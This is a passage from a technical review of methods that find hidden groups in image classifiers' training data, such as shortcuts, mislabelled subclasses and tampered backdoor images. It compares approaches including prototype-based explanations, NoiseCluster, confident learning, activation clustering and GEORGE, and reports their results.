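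Delzer and Bender report that SpRAy struggled with complex features and with severe imbalance between the groups. This is a serious limitation because the rare images, such as horses without a tag in a class where nearly all have one, are often the ones a correction method needs most. Still, Delzer and Bender know of no other broadly suitable way to obtain group labels except annotating images by hand. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, the method that most consistently improved the classifiers, does not need group labels. It adds altered versions of training images to the dataset to break the link between the shortcut and the class.

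### Strategic cluster graphs

A drawback of clustering heatmaps is that the results depend on where things appear in the image. Fel and colleagues' strategic cluster graph avoids this by comparing how important each concept was for the prediction, wherever it appeared.

Like Vitry and colleagues, they use non-negative matrix factorisation, here to split the penultimate activations *a* of each image in a class into concept vectors *v₁*, *v₂* and so on:

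a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …

The amounts *u* show how strongly each concept is present, but not whether the network uses it. Fel and colleagues therefore compute an importance for each concept with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients while the concepts increase from a baseline to their actual amounts. The last step from the penultimate layer to the logit is linear, so with a baseline of zero the result is simply

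importance of concept i = uᵢ × (vᵢ · w)

where *w* holds the weights of the class. Added together, the importances approximately equal the logit minus the bias. They work like a contribution vector, but with one entry per concept instead of one per unit.

UMAP then turns the lists of importances into a flat map. Two images lie close together if similar concepts drove their scores, even if the images look different or have different activations. Winter and summer photographs of horses would lie close together if the network recognised both by the animal's shape. Each point's colour shows which concept was most important for that image.

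The researchers also report each concept's prevalence (how often it is the most important one) and reliability (the network's accuracy on those images). In a ResNet-50, the texture of the peel was the most important concept for 90% of the lemon images. A pile of round, yellow objects was a far less reliable concept, and the network was right on only 40% of the images where it was the most important. For the "espresso" images, the network relied on more varied concepts, including foam, latte art, transparent cups and the handle of the cup.

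The same map can help explain mistakes. The network labelled an orange "lemon" because of the texture of its peel, and a cathedral roof "lemon" because it was shaped like a lemon wedge. These explanations come from attribution, and Fel and colleagues did not edit the photographs to confirm them. The map also gives each image only one colour, even when the prediction depends almost equally on two concepts.

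Using the penultimate layer has a theoretical advantage. One way to test importance scores is to remove concepts one by one, starting with the most important, and record how quickly the class score falls. Fel and colleagues proved that for this layer, integrated gradients and three other attribution methods give the best possible order of removal. The proof does not cover earlier layers or show that the concepts match what people would call visual features.

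### Prototypes of a class

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) presents prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), a method that uses relevance to describe what is normal for a class and to flag images that differ. PCX uses LRP to compute the relevance of every unit in a chosen layer, rather than a heatmap of pixels. It adds up each convolutional unit's relevance over all positions, so it matters less where in the image a feature appears.

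The method divides each vector by the sum of its absolute values, so each entry shows one unit's share of the total. In the horse example, the shape photos have shares of 95% for shape and 5% for the tag, and the tag photos have the reverse. The division removes information about the size of the score, so an image with weak evidence can look normal if its mix of evidence is normal.

Dreyer and colleagues then fit a Gaussian mixture to the relevance vectors of each class. Each Gaussian in the mixture represents one prediction strategy. Its mean μ is the prototype, which people can inspect by viewing the training images nearest to it. For a new image with relevance vector ν, the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the mixture's density at ν) measures how typical the vector is, and a low value marks the image as an outlier. The difference ν − μ shows which units have more or less relevance than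 in the prototype. For one photograph of a flamingo, they found more relevance on water and less on the colour red.

The user has to choose the number of prototypes. With a single prototype, the typical "fireboat" image showed a boat spraying water, while using more prototypes separated spraying boats from those that were not spraying. Estimates of the clouds' shapes also become unstable when a class has few images.

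### Relevance compared with activations

It is hard to test whether prototypes match real strategies because nobody knows an ImageNet classifier's true strategies. Dreyer and colleagues used related classes as a substitute. They pooled images from eight classes of one animal family, such as eight kinds of cat, and fitted eight prototypes. Coverage is the share of new images that the method assigns to the right prototype, and random guessing would score 12.5%.

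To test outlier detection, they added images from five other classes of the same family and measured how well the likelihood separated these from images of the original eight classes. The score is the AUC in percent, where guessing gives 50. To test stability, they fitted prototypes to different subsets of the data and compared them by cosine similarity, also in percent.

The table compares relevance vectors from the LRP ε-rule with activations, averaged over the layers of each network. The ranges for activations cover both the maximum and the average of a unit's outputs over the image.

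| | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, relevance | 56.4 | 66.5 | 71.3 |
| Coverage, activations | 24.8–27.5 | 39.5–41.6 | 36.1 |
| Outlier detection, relevance | 70.9 | 78.8 | 82.8 |
| Outlier detection, activations | 54.3–55.8 | 57.7–60.8 | 57.3–60.2 |
| Stability, relevance | 91.7 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Stability, activations | 98.7–99.3 | 98.8–99.2 | 92.8–99.1 |

Relevance gave much better coverage and outlier detection than activation in all three networks. Its prototypes were usually less stable, but part of this difference may come from measuring stability with cosine similarity. Activation prototypes spread their values more evenly over the units, and any two vectors with evenly spread positive values have a high cosine similarity, even if they represent different things.

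The advantage of relevance may be smaller within a real class. The eight stand-in groups are classes that the network learned to tell apart, while real strategies within a class share one label. Relevance also depends on which class's score LRP starts from. This choice can differ between the eight groups, which would help to separate them, but it is the same for every image within a real class.

Coverage also depends on the attribution method. A combination of LRP rules that produces cleaner heatmaps had a coverage of only 42% to 57%. Replacing the Gaussian mixture with k-means lowered coverage by just 1 to 4 percentage points.

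### Cats in cartons

In a VGG-16, Dreyer and colleagues found two unexpected strategies for the ImageNet class "carton". The feature that most distinguished the typical prototype was a grey watermark in Chinese characters across the whole picture. This agrees with an earlier finding by Anders and colleagues, who used heatmaps on the same type of network. An outlier score would not have flagged the watermark because it was part of the typical pattern, so one has to inspect the prototypes as well as the outliers.

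The second strategy did appear among the outliers, in a group of photographs of cats sitting in cartons. Features of the cats had positive relevance for "carton", and the network gave these photographs a high probability for the class. When the researchers increased the number of prototypes, one of them represented this group. Cats evidently appear with cartons often enough in the training images for the network to use them to predict the class, but a direct test would be to remove the cat and measure how far the score falls.

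Other prototypes showed white wolves behind fences, dogs with tennis balls and, in the class "tiger cat", tigers. Some prototypes depended on image quality. Many training images for "Windsor tie" have a low resolution, and in one prototype, blur had high relevance. As a result, the method accepted a blurry picture from an unrelated dataset as a normal tie. A high likelihood therefore means that the network processed an image similarly to its training images, and it can repeat the mistakes it made on them.

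### Beyond whole-image labels

Classifiers give one answer per image, but other networks label every pixel (segmentation) or draw boxes around objects (detection). In *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) applied PCX to both tasks for the first time, using drone photographs of a flood. For detection, they computed one relevance vector per box, so each car in a photograph can be grouped separately.

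With four prototypes, the "car" detections split into white passenger cars, dark passenger cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. The blurry group made up 11% of the training samples, and Heydari and colleagues suggest warning users when a new detection falls into it. They took these relevance vectors from a layer near the input, which may be one reason the groups follow colour so closely. For the flood, they used ten prototypes, which included long, narrow stretches of water, wide flooded plains and small floods at street level.

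They also compared attributions with activations by deleting or inserting units in order of importance. Ranking units by activation predicted changes in the output only slightly better than a random order, while the LRP ε-rule and two gradient methods did much better.

In one validation image, the detector mistook a window in a roof for a white car. PCX flagged the detection as an outlier because a concept for the side windows of white vehicles was far more relevant than in the nearest prototype. This is a single example from a detector trained on 435 images, and the researchers do not report how often the method misses errors or flags correct detections as outliers.

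## Groups made of mislabelled or tampered images

Mislabelled images can form a group when many similar images receive the same wrong label. Suppose 65 of the 1,300 training images in an ImageNet class are mislabelled. If the errors are random, the 65 images could come from any of the other 999 classes, and few of them would show the same thing. A density clustering method with a minimum group size of five would probably leave most of them ungrouped. If all 65 show tigers, the network is likely to give them similar activations, and they can form a group.

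The way ImageNet was built makes such systematic errors likely. Its makers collected pictures through keyword searches, then asked online workers whether each one contained the object in question. The workers could reject a picture but not suggest a better label. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) argues that the workers may have been unable to correct certain errors, so the contents of a class depend heavily on the image search. If a class name has two meanings, the search returns pictures of both.

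### Ambiguous class names

Dreyer and colleagues found several such cases when they fitted eight prototypes to the relevance vectors of each class:

| Class | Intended contents | What some prototypes showed |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger cat | Striped domestic cats | Tigers |
| Passenger car | Railway carriages | Buses and cars |
| Lacewing | Lacewings | Leopard Lacewing butterflies, a different insect |
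| Lynx | Wild cats | Blue Lynx Ragdolls, a breed of domestic cat |

The same method also split correctly labelled images of hens by colour and of polar bears by their surroundings. A person therefore has to look at the images to tell whether a group reflects faulty data or ordinary variation within the class, and looking does not always settle the question. For "buckeye", a kind of chestnut, one prototype showed whole trees with no visible nut, and Dreyer and colleagues leave open whether such pictures belong in the class.

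WordNet, the dictionary that supplied ImageNet's class names, also uses "tiger cat" for a wild cat of Central and South America, and Kisel and colleagues found some of these animals in ImageNet's "tiger cat" class. The model that flagged the tigers labelled 57% of the class's training images "tabby", which is a separate ImageNet class, and only 7% "tiger cat". The definitions of the two classes overlap, so neither label is clearly right for many of the domestic cats.

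### How NoiseCluster corrects a group

In *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2023) studied labelling errors concentrated in one subclass. They call label noise subclass-dominant when more of a subclass's images carry one particular wrong label than the right one. For example, annotators might label most Sphynx cats as dogs because the cats have no whiskers.

Networks usually learn patterns shared by many images before they memorise exceptions, so many methods for handling wrong labels stop training early and distrust any label the network has not yet learned. These methods fail when a group of similar images shares the same wrong label. Bai and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by changing the label of every airplane on the ground to "automobile", which made 2.7% of all labels wrong. The network learned these labels early, because the mislabelled images resembled each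 other and almost no similar images were still labelled "airplane".

Their method, NoiseCluster, uses a network that has trained for longer:

1. Train the network on the uncorrected labels well past the usual early stopping point.
2. Record the penultimate activations of all training images and reduce them to two dimensions with t-SNE.
3. Within each class, group the images with DBSCAN, a density clustering method.
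4. Assume that the largest group in each class has the right label and treat the other groups as suspicious.
5. Measure the distance from each suspicious group to the images of each class, averaging the 20 smallest distances, and give the whole group the label of the nearest class.
6. Continue training with the corrected labels.

Using the smallest distances means a group of mislabelled whales only has to be near some of the aquatic mammals. An average over the whole class would also include otters and beavers, which may be far from the whales.

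To test the method, the researchers built a dataset from the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, which have five subclasses each. In each class, they relabelled part of one subclass as the next class, so that some whales, for example, were labelled "fish". The table shows the percentage accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

| Share of wrong labels in the training set | 12% | 16% | 18% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
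| Ordinary training | 70.4 | 67.4 | 66.3 | 65.2 |
| Best of seven earlier methods | 72.6 | 68.9 | 67.8 | 67.0 |
| NoiseCluster | 80.2 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 72.7 |

NoiseCluster's lead is smallest at 20%, possibly because every whale in the training set is then labelled "fish" and the nearest correctly labelled animals are other aquatic mammals. At 12%, two fifths of the whales keep their correct label and can attract the mislabelled ones.

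In a further experiment, a ResNet-18 trained with 20% of the labels wrong reached 68.5% accuracy, compared with 85.2% when all labels were correct. Retraining only its last layer with correct labels raised accuracy to 81.7%, so the earlier layers had kept most of the information needed to separate whales from fish. This is why the penultimate layer is useful here. When the wrong labels were spread randomly over the classes, the same retraining raised accuracy only from 72.3% to 73.4%.

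Bai and colleagues also tested NoiseCluster on Clothing1M, a collection of about a million clothing photographs from the internet. It reached 75.5% accuracy, compared with 69.2% for ordinary training and 74.8% for the best earlier method. In one cluster of leather jackets, 313 were labelled as trench coats and only 23 were correctly labelled as jackets. Other errors did not form groups. For example, sweaters and knitwear were mixed together because they differ mainly in material rather than appearance.

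### When the largest group is wrong

The fourth step of NoiseCluster assumes that the largest group is correct and that the smaller ones are suspicious, but either assumption can be wrong.

A correctly labelled minority subclass can also form a small, separate group, and NoiseCluster would give it the label of another class. In each merged CIFAR-10 class, for example, NoiseCluster would have kept the slightly larger of the two clusters and relabelled the other, although every label was correct by that experiment's rules. NoiseCluster's own test dataset does not measure this risk well, because every class in it contains a planted group of errors.

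The largest group in a class can also be the mislabelled one. In ImageNet's validation set, Luccioni and Rolnick found that only 2 of the 50 images labelled "black-footed ferret" showed one. Almost all the others showed domestic ferrets, mostly photographed indoors. The error rate was 96% for "rock crab" and 92% for "kit fox", and at least half the labels were wrong in 16 of the 269 wildlife classes. The training images may not have the same mixture, but if a training class did, NoiseCluster would keep the wrong labels and might relabel the few correctly labelled images.

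Some groups cannot be relabelled correctly because no class fits them. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation images and found that 3.8% contain no object from any ImageNet class. Bai and colleagues saw similar cases in WebVision, another dataset collected from the internet, where many of the pictures wrongly labelled "electric ray" were simply black and white.

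NoiseCluster's settings also limit what it can find. In its experiments, DBSCAN needed about 100 neighbouring images to start a group, so errors in an ImageNet class of 1,300 images would have to make up nearly 8% of the class to form one. Bai and colleagues add that the method may struggle when wrong and right images are close in meaning, because the errors then merge with the main group.

### Human errors in CLIP space

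The whales and airplanes were planted errors, but *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (Lim, Larson and Leach, 2024) looks for groups among real human errors. The data is CIFAR-10N, which adds labels from online workers to the CIFAR-10 training images. In the version the paper uses, 17% to 18% of the labels are wrong.

They wanted to find errors that a network learns as a pattern instead of memorising one by one. To do this, they trained 1,500 networks, each without a random 30% of a selected set of images. For each image, they estimated how often a network predicts the given label in two cases:

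memorisation = P(given label | image in training set) − P(given label | image left out)

If a network predicts "horse" for a deer even when that photograph was not in its training set, it must have learned the error from other images. Lim and colleagues selected the wrong labels for which both probabilities exceeded 0.6 and marked them on a t-SNE map of CLIP representations. Some of these images formed tight groups inside the region of the correct class, especially among deer and cats. The wrong label was often the nearest other class, such as "horse" for deer. Some of these deer looked like moose, which have no class in CIFAR-10.

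This is evidence that some human labelling errors form groups, but it doesn't show that most do. The researchers had selected errors that networks learn easily, and they judged the groups by eye on a map that can show clusters that aren't in the data. They also saw errors along the borders between classes.

They then created artificial errors of this kind by choosing random centres on the map and changing all labels within a fixed radius. Several methods designed for noisy labels did worse on these errors than on the same number of errors near the network's decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 4.5 to 9.0 percentage points lower when 35% of the labels were wrong, and 13.9 to 30.1 points lower at the higher noise level. The higher level is unlikely in a carefully labelled dataset, so the 35% result is more relevant in practice.

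### Finding errors without groups

Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed, looks for wrong labels using only the network's class probabilities. It has three steps:

1. Split the dataset into parts, and compute each image's probabilities with a network that did not train on that image.
2. For each class, compute a threshold, which is the average probability of the class over all images with its label.
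3. Count an image with label *i* as a probable member of another class *j* if its probability for *j* reaches the threshold for *j*. If it reaches several thresholds, choose the class with the highest probability.

Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for "horse" and 0.6 for "cow". A photograph labelled "horse" counts as a probable cow if the network gives "cow" a probability of 0.65. Separate thresholds help because a network may be more confident about some classes than others. In ImageNet, the method estimated that 645 images of missiles were labelled "projectile". Removing suspected errors before training moderately improved a ResNet's accuracy.

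Confident learning can find single errors that no clustering method would group. But its theory assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the image. Errors concentrated in one subclass break this assumption. A network that has learned from hundreds of leather jackets labelled as trench coats will probably predict "trench coat" for the next one, so the method would accept the wrong labels and might flag the 23 correct ones as errors. Something similar happened in the Clothing1M experiment, which began by selecting images that the network was confident about and discarded those 23.

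Low confidence is still a useful sign that a label is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ranked ImageNet's validation images by the average probability that 66 classifiers gave to the label. Among the lowest-ranked 3.8%, 58% of the labels were wrong, compared with 11.1% overall. These were only about a fifth of all the wrong labels, however, and many of the other low-ranked images were correctly labelled but showed several objects. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports that the errors flagged by confident learning in CIFAR-10 did not match those that people recognised.

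Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, go back to the activations but compare each image with two whole classes instead of looking for groups. Their method, ALED, projects the penultimate activations onto the line between the two class averages and onto a few random directions. It then fits a Gaussian to each class using the images that lie closest together, so that a few wrong labels have little effect. An image is suspicious if

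density under the other label / density under the given label > 2

ALED averages the densities over ten such fits. The researchers tested it on medical images after randomly changing 5% of the labels. The table shows the results for a pretrained DenseNet.

| Dataset | Errors found, ALED | Errors found, confident learning | Flagged images that were errors, ALED | Flagged images that were errors, confident learning |
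|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 84.7% | 42.3% | 84.1% | 94.2% |
| BloodMNIST | 90.7% | 28.9% | 96.3% | 100% |
| RetinaMNIST | 46.9% | 14.2% | 32.2% | 25.5% |
| BreastMNIST | 7.4% | 0% | 28.6% | 0% |

ALED found far more label errors than confident learning on three of the datasets, usually with slightly lower precision. Both methods failed on BreastMNIST, which has only 546 training images. In a separate test on PneumoniaMNIST with 10% wrong labels, removing the images ALED flagged and retraining reduced test errors by 33.8%, compared with 6.2% for confident learning.

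These results concern random errors, so they do not show how ALED handles a compact group. The method also works on only two classes at a time, and its advantage shrank when the networks had no pretraining. Its robust fit tolerates outliers only up to half of a class, which would not be enough for a class like "black-footed ferret".

### Activation clustering for tampered images

Some wrong labels are deliberate. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds images to the training set that have an inserted mark and a chosen wrong label, such as stop signs with a sticker that are labelled as speed limits. The trained network then classifies any stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit. It still classifies ordinary signs correctly, so a normal accuracy test doesn't reveal the attack.

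Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that the network recognises one kind of "speed limit" image by the usual features of a speed limit sign and the other by a stop sign plus a sticker. Their defence records the last hidden layer's activations for every training image in a class and reduces them to ten numbers per image with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions. It then splits the images into two groups with k-means.

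In handwritten digits with 10% tampered images, splitting the activations with k-means put 99.97% of the images in the correct group, while clustering the raw pixels in the same way reached only 58.6%. On traffic signs, the split was perfect. For digits, it was still 99.9% accurate when the researchers merged 7, 8 and 9 into one class and added tampered images of 4, 5 and 6. k-means could have separated the 7s from the 9s instead, but their activations differed much less than those of tampered and untampered images. The merged CIFAR-10 classes show that natural subclasses can separate more clearly than these digits did, so k-means may not isolate the tampered images in every class.

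k-means returns two groups even if nobody has tampered with the class. Chen and colleagues therefore compared three ways to judge the split. The most reliable was to train a new network without one of the groups and let it classify the missing images. They divided the number of images that received their given label by the number that received the most common other label. The table gives the ranges over ten classes, nine of images and one of film reviews.

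| Check | Tampered classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Given label divided by most common other label | 0–0.13 | 3.5–316 |
| Share of images in the smaller group | 9–29% | 30–47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09–0.33 | 0.07–0.11 |

Only the first check separates the two kinds of class by a wide margin. A small group is weak evidence of mislabelling or tampering, since a rare subclass would also produce one.

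The new network also shows which class the tampered images came from. Chen and colleagues restored those labels and continued training, which reduced the test error for each digit from 31–35% to less than 2%.

The defence can fail when the mark is subtle, because the activations of tampered and clean images may then not separate well (*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, 2021). A class without a suspicious group may therefore still contain tampered images.

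### Confirming that the labels are wrong

A first check is to compare the suspicious group with images from other classes. If a group labelled "tiger cat" lies among correctly labelled tigers, its label is probably wrong. When mislabelled images form a tight group, however, an image's nearest neighbours can all have the same wrong label, so Lim and colleagues used the 100 nearest neighbours in CLIP space instead of the 10 to 50 used in an earlier method.

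It can also help to use the leave-out test from activation clustering, which involves training a network without the suspicious images and checking whether it labels them "tiger". The test is less conclusive for natural groups than for tampered ones, because a network trained without a rare subclass may also misclassify it. Even in a clean class of handwritten digits, the network gave only 57% of the images in one left-out group their own label.

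People then need to examine the images without seeing the current label. The images should be mixed with others from the class so that annotators cannot guess which ones are under suspicion. Annotators should also name the object themselves, because many of ImageNet's errors got through when people were asked only to confirm a suggested label. AI models are not yet a safe substitute for human annotators. Guo used one person's blind labels to estimate that 10% of the labels were wrong in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong. Two models that process images and text found only 4%.

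Volkov and colleagues note that a majority vote reduces random mistakes but not a misunderstanding that all annotators share. Their annotators first looked through each class and wrote a working definition, which they revised as new cases appeared. For animals, it may take an expert to recognise the error. Luccioni and Rolnick recruited 20 specialists and allowed them to answer "maybe". Even careful relabelling leaves some doubt. Guo found that two complete relabellings of ImageNet's validation set agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the images.

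The last check is to correct the labels, retrain the network and measure its accuracy again. The test labels must also be correct, and *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) shows that they often aren't. ImageNet's validation set also has tigers labelled "tiger cat", so a network that has learned to call them "tiger" would be marked wrong for correct answers. It also helps to retrain a second network after removing the same number of random images from the class. If both networks improve equally, the gain did not come from correcting the group.

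## Groups that are unlabelled subclasses or shortcuts

A classifier can fail on a group of images even when all their labels are correct. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) describe hidden stratification, in which a class contains unlabelled subsets that can affect how well the classifier works. The classifier can fail on a small subset and still have a high average accuracy for the class, because the larger subsets dominate the average. This is a particular danger in medicine, where serious forms of a disease are often rarer than mild ones.

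### The chest drains

Their main example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. The researchers examined a network trained on CXR-14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions. The labels do not record drains, but 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had one.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share of positive predictions that were correct |
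|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 60% |

The AUC of 0.87 for all cases together obscures the classifier's weak performance on patients without a drain. These patients need the classifier most, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, and a drain means doctors have already found and treated it.

A radiologist looking through the network's errors first noticed that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no drain, and then labelled the drains in the test set. The researchers later tested whether clustering could have found the same split. They ran k-means, with two to five clusters, on the vectors that the network computes for the pneumothorax images just before its class probabilities. They picked a pair of clusters with very different error rates and distant centres. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those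 in the low-error cluster. A reviewer comparing the two would probably have noticed the drains.

The same procedure failed on MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". The AUC was 0.98 for images with implanted metal and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, but the high-error and low-error clusters contained similar shares of both. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, so errors caused by subtle differences in how an image was taken may not form a cluster.

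The accuracy gap alone doesn't prove that the network uses the drain, because untreated pneumothoraces can be so small that radiologists often miss them too. Stronger evidence comes from *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), which reports that classifiers gave higher scores for pneumothorax when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. The size of the pneumothorax can't explain the higher scores in patients who didn't have one. But patients with drains may differ in other visible ways, so editing the drain out of the image would be a more direct test.

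### Other reasons why a subclass does worse

A subclass can have low accuracy without any shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues demonstrated two other causes using a network trained on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100. When they removed 75% of the dolphins from the training set, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on aquatic mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. When they instead gave a quarter of the mountain images random wrong labels, accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 73%.

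Some subclasses are also harder to recognise. A network for hip fractures found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

### How GEORGE finds and uses groups

The method that Sohoni and colleagues developed, GEORGE, uses clusters to retrain a classifier. It needs only the ordinary class labels:

1. Train a network on the class labels and record the penultimate activations.
2. Reduce the activations of each class to two dimensions with UMAP. Alternatively, keep only one number per image, its position along the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the classes.
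3. Fit Gaussian mixtures with two to ten clusters and choose the version with the highest silhouette score.
4. Over-cluster by splitting each cluster into five smaller ones. Keep a smaller cluster if it has enough images and a higher silhouette score than the same images had before the split. This step applies only to the two-dimensional version.
5. Train a new network to minimise the loss of whichever cluster currently has the highest loss.

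The fourth step is there because k-means and Gaussian mixtures often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. The missed clusters were often the rare subclasses with the most errors. Splitting every cluster without a filter would create false groups and make the worst group look worse than it is.

The last step is called worst-group training, or group distributionally robust optimisation. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, whereas worst-group training minimises

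max over groups g of (average loss of the images in g)

Suppose a horse class has 950 photos with a source tag and 50 without. One network has an average loss of 0.1 on the tagged photos and 2.0 on the untagged ones, and a second network has losses of 0.3 and 0.6. The first network is better by the standard of ordinary training because its overall average loss is 0.195, compared with 0.315 for the second. Under worst-group training, the second is better because its highest group loss is 0.6 instead of 2.0.

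### What GEORGE improved

Sohoni and colleagues compared GEORGE with ordinary training and with worst-group training that used the true subclass labels. The table shows results for the worst subclass in each dataset, and for two subclasses in the skin-lesion data.

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | GEORGE | True subclass labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, accuracy | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
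| Handwritten digits, accuracy | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| CelebA, accuracy | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| Skin lesions without a coloured patch, AUC | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.923 |
| Skin lesions that needed a biopsy, AUC | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 |

On average, GEORGE reduced the error on the worst subclass by 22%, while training with the true subclass labels reduced it by 51%. These reductions are relative. On Waterbirds, for example, GEORGE lowered the error from 36.7% to 23.8%, a 35% reduction. Overall accuracy fell slightly on the first three datasets, by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points.

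The clusters often matched the subclasses poorly. In Waterbirds, one cluster contained 91% of the waterbirds photographed on land, but these images made up only 19% of the cluster. For Waterbirds and CelebA, GEORGE used the one-number version instead of UMAP. The researchers acknowledge that this amounts to picking out images the first network got wrong or nearly wrong. That can work when a rare subclass causes many of the errors, but it does little to show a reviewer what the images share.

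On CelebA, the clusters missed the blond men so badly that GEORGE did worse than two controls, one that used the two classes as the groups for worst-group training and one that used random groups. The improvement from 40.3% to 53.7% is therefore not evidence that the clusters were useful. With clusters from BiT, an outside encoder, accuracy on the worst subclass rose to 87.3%, almost as high as with the true labels.

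Clusters can also expose subclasses that a classifier handles poorly, without any retraining. On Waterbirds, the ordinary classifier was 97.3% accurate overall but only 76.8% accurate on its worst cluster. Its accuracy on the worst true subclass was 63.3%, so the cluster revealed the problem but understated it. On the digits, 60% of runs split the sevens into two styles. One small cluster, on which accuracy was below 90%, consisted largely of sevens written with a crossbar, a subclass that nobody had labelled.

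### Coloured patches on skin-lesion images

The skin-lesion dataset contained both a shortcut and a difficult subclass. The classifier had to separate benign lesions from malignant ones, and 48% of the benign images, all from one source, showed a brightly coloured patch beside the lesion. A network can easily recognise these images as benign by the patch, which is unrelated to the lesion itself.

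In over 99% of cases, images with and without a patch fell into different clusters. In 70% of runs, the benign images without a patch split further. At least 77% of the images in one cluster showed lesions that had needed a biopsy, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster. Doctors also found these lesions hard to judge.

The ordinary classifier's AUC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 when the benign images had no patch and 0.875 when they showed biopsied lesions. Worst-group training did not improve the last two figures much, even with true labels for the patches. With those labels, it also didn't substantially reduce the training loss on images without a patch. Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these images are simply harder to classify. Finding the groups was still useful because it showed that the overall AUC overstated the classifier's performance.

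### Easy and hard leaves

Newer methods look directly for training images that break the usual pattern. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, split each class by whether the network classifies its images correctly:

1. Train a network on the class labels.
2. Mark each training image "easy" if the network gets it right and "hard" if it gets it wrong.
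3. Give each class two outputs, called leaves, one for its easy images and one for its hard images.
4. Train the network to predict the correct leaf, and read the class from the leaf with the highest score.
5. Split the leaves again if this does not lower accuracy too much on the worst group in the validation data, where the groups come from the network's own predicted leaves.

Networks tend to learn simple shortcuts first. Suppose 950 of 1,000 birds have the expected background, and 98% of the time the network predicts the class that matches the background. It misclassifies 19 of the 950 birds and 49 of the 50 on unexpected backgrounds. Those 50 birds account for 5% of the dataset but 72% of the errors.

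After the first split, the hard landbird leaf received 82% of the landbirds on water. The hard leaf for blond hair received 73% of the blond men, and the hard leaf for benign lesions received 47% of the benign images without a patch. These figures don't measure how pure the leaves are. The Waterbirds training set has 19 times as many landbirds on land as on water, so a small share of the landbirds on land could outnumber the landbirds on water in the hard leaf.

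Garg and colleagues then used heatmaps to compare what the leaves respond to:

| Dataset | Easy leaf | Hard leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, waterbird | Water and surroundings | The bird's body |
| Skin lesions, benign | The coloured patch | The lesion |
| CelebA, blond | The lower face | The hair |

One would expect this pattern if the easy images rely on a shortcut and the hard ones do not. However, the heatmaps show only five random images per leaf, and the researchers did not check the heatmaps by editing the images. The heatmaps also come from a network trained to treat the two sets differently, so they are only indirect evidence about how an ordinary classifier recognises the same images.

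Accuracy on the worst group was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, both well above GEORGE. ExMap, an earlier method that clusters heatmaps, reached 92.5% and 84.4%. On the handwritten digits, the leaves gave no improvement over ordinary training. The method also lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 95.7% to 88.4%, a considerable drawback if errors on all images matter equally.

### Testing predictions with blur

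Splitting images by errors fails once a network has memorised the exceptions and classifies every training image correctly. For this case, Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes blurring each training image and flagging it if the predicted label changes. The premise is that a network recognises most images by a shared rule but memorises the exceptions one by one, which makes its predictions for them fragile.

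| Waterbirds training images | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The test flagged 70.4% of the birds on unexpected backgrounds, but these birds made up only 36.6% of the flagged images. Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images and trained a new network on the four resulting groups, sampling each equally often. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the groups came from true labels. Accuracy on the two common groups fell by at most 1.9 percentage points. A mistaken flag does little harm here because the network is only trained on an ordinary image more often.

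These results come from one dataset and one training run, and Kumar did not test other amounts of blur. The dataset may also favour the method, because blur removes fine detail from a bird but leaves the colour of a large background. A prediction may therefore change because the network relies on the background rather than because it memorised the image. If the shortcut is small, such as a source tag, blur could erase it and cause the method to flag the wrong images.

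### Specialists interpret 30 clusters

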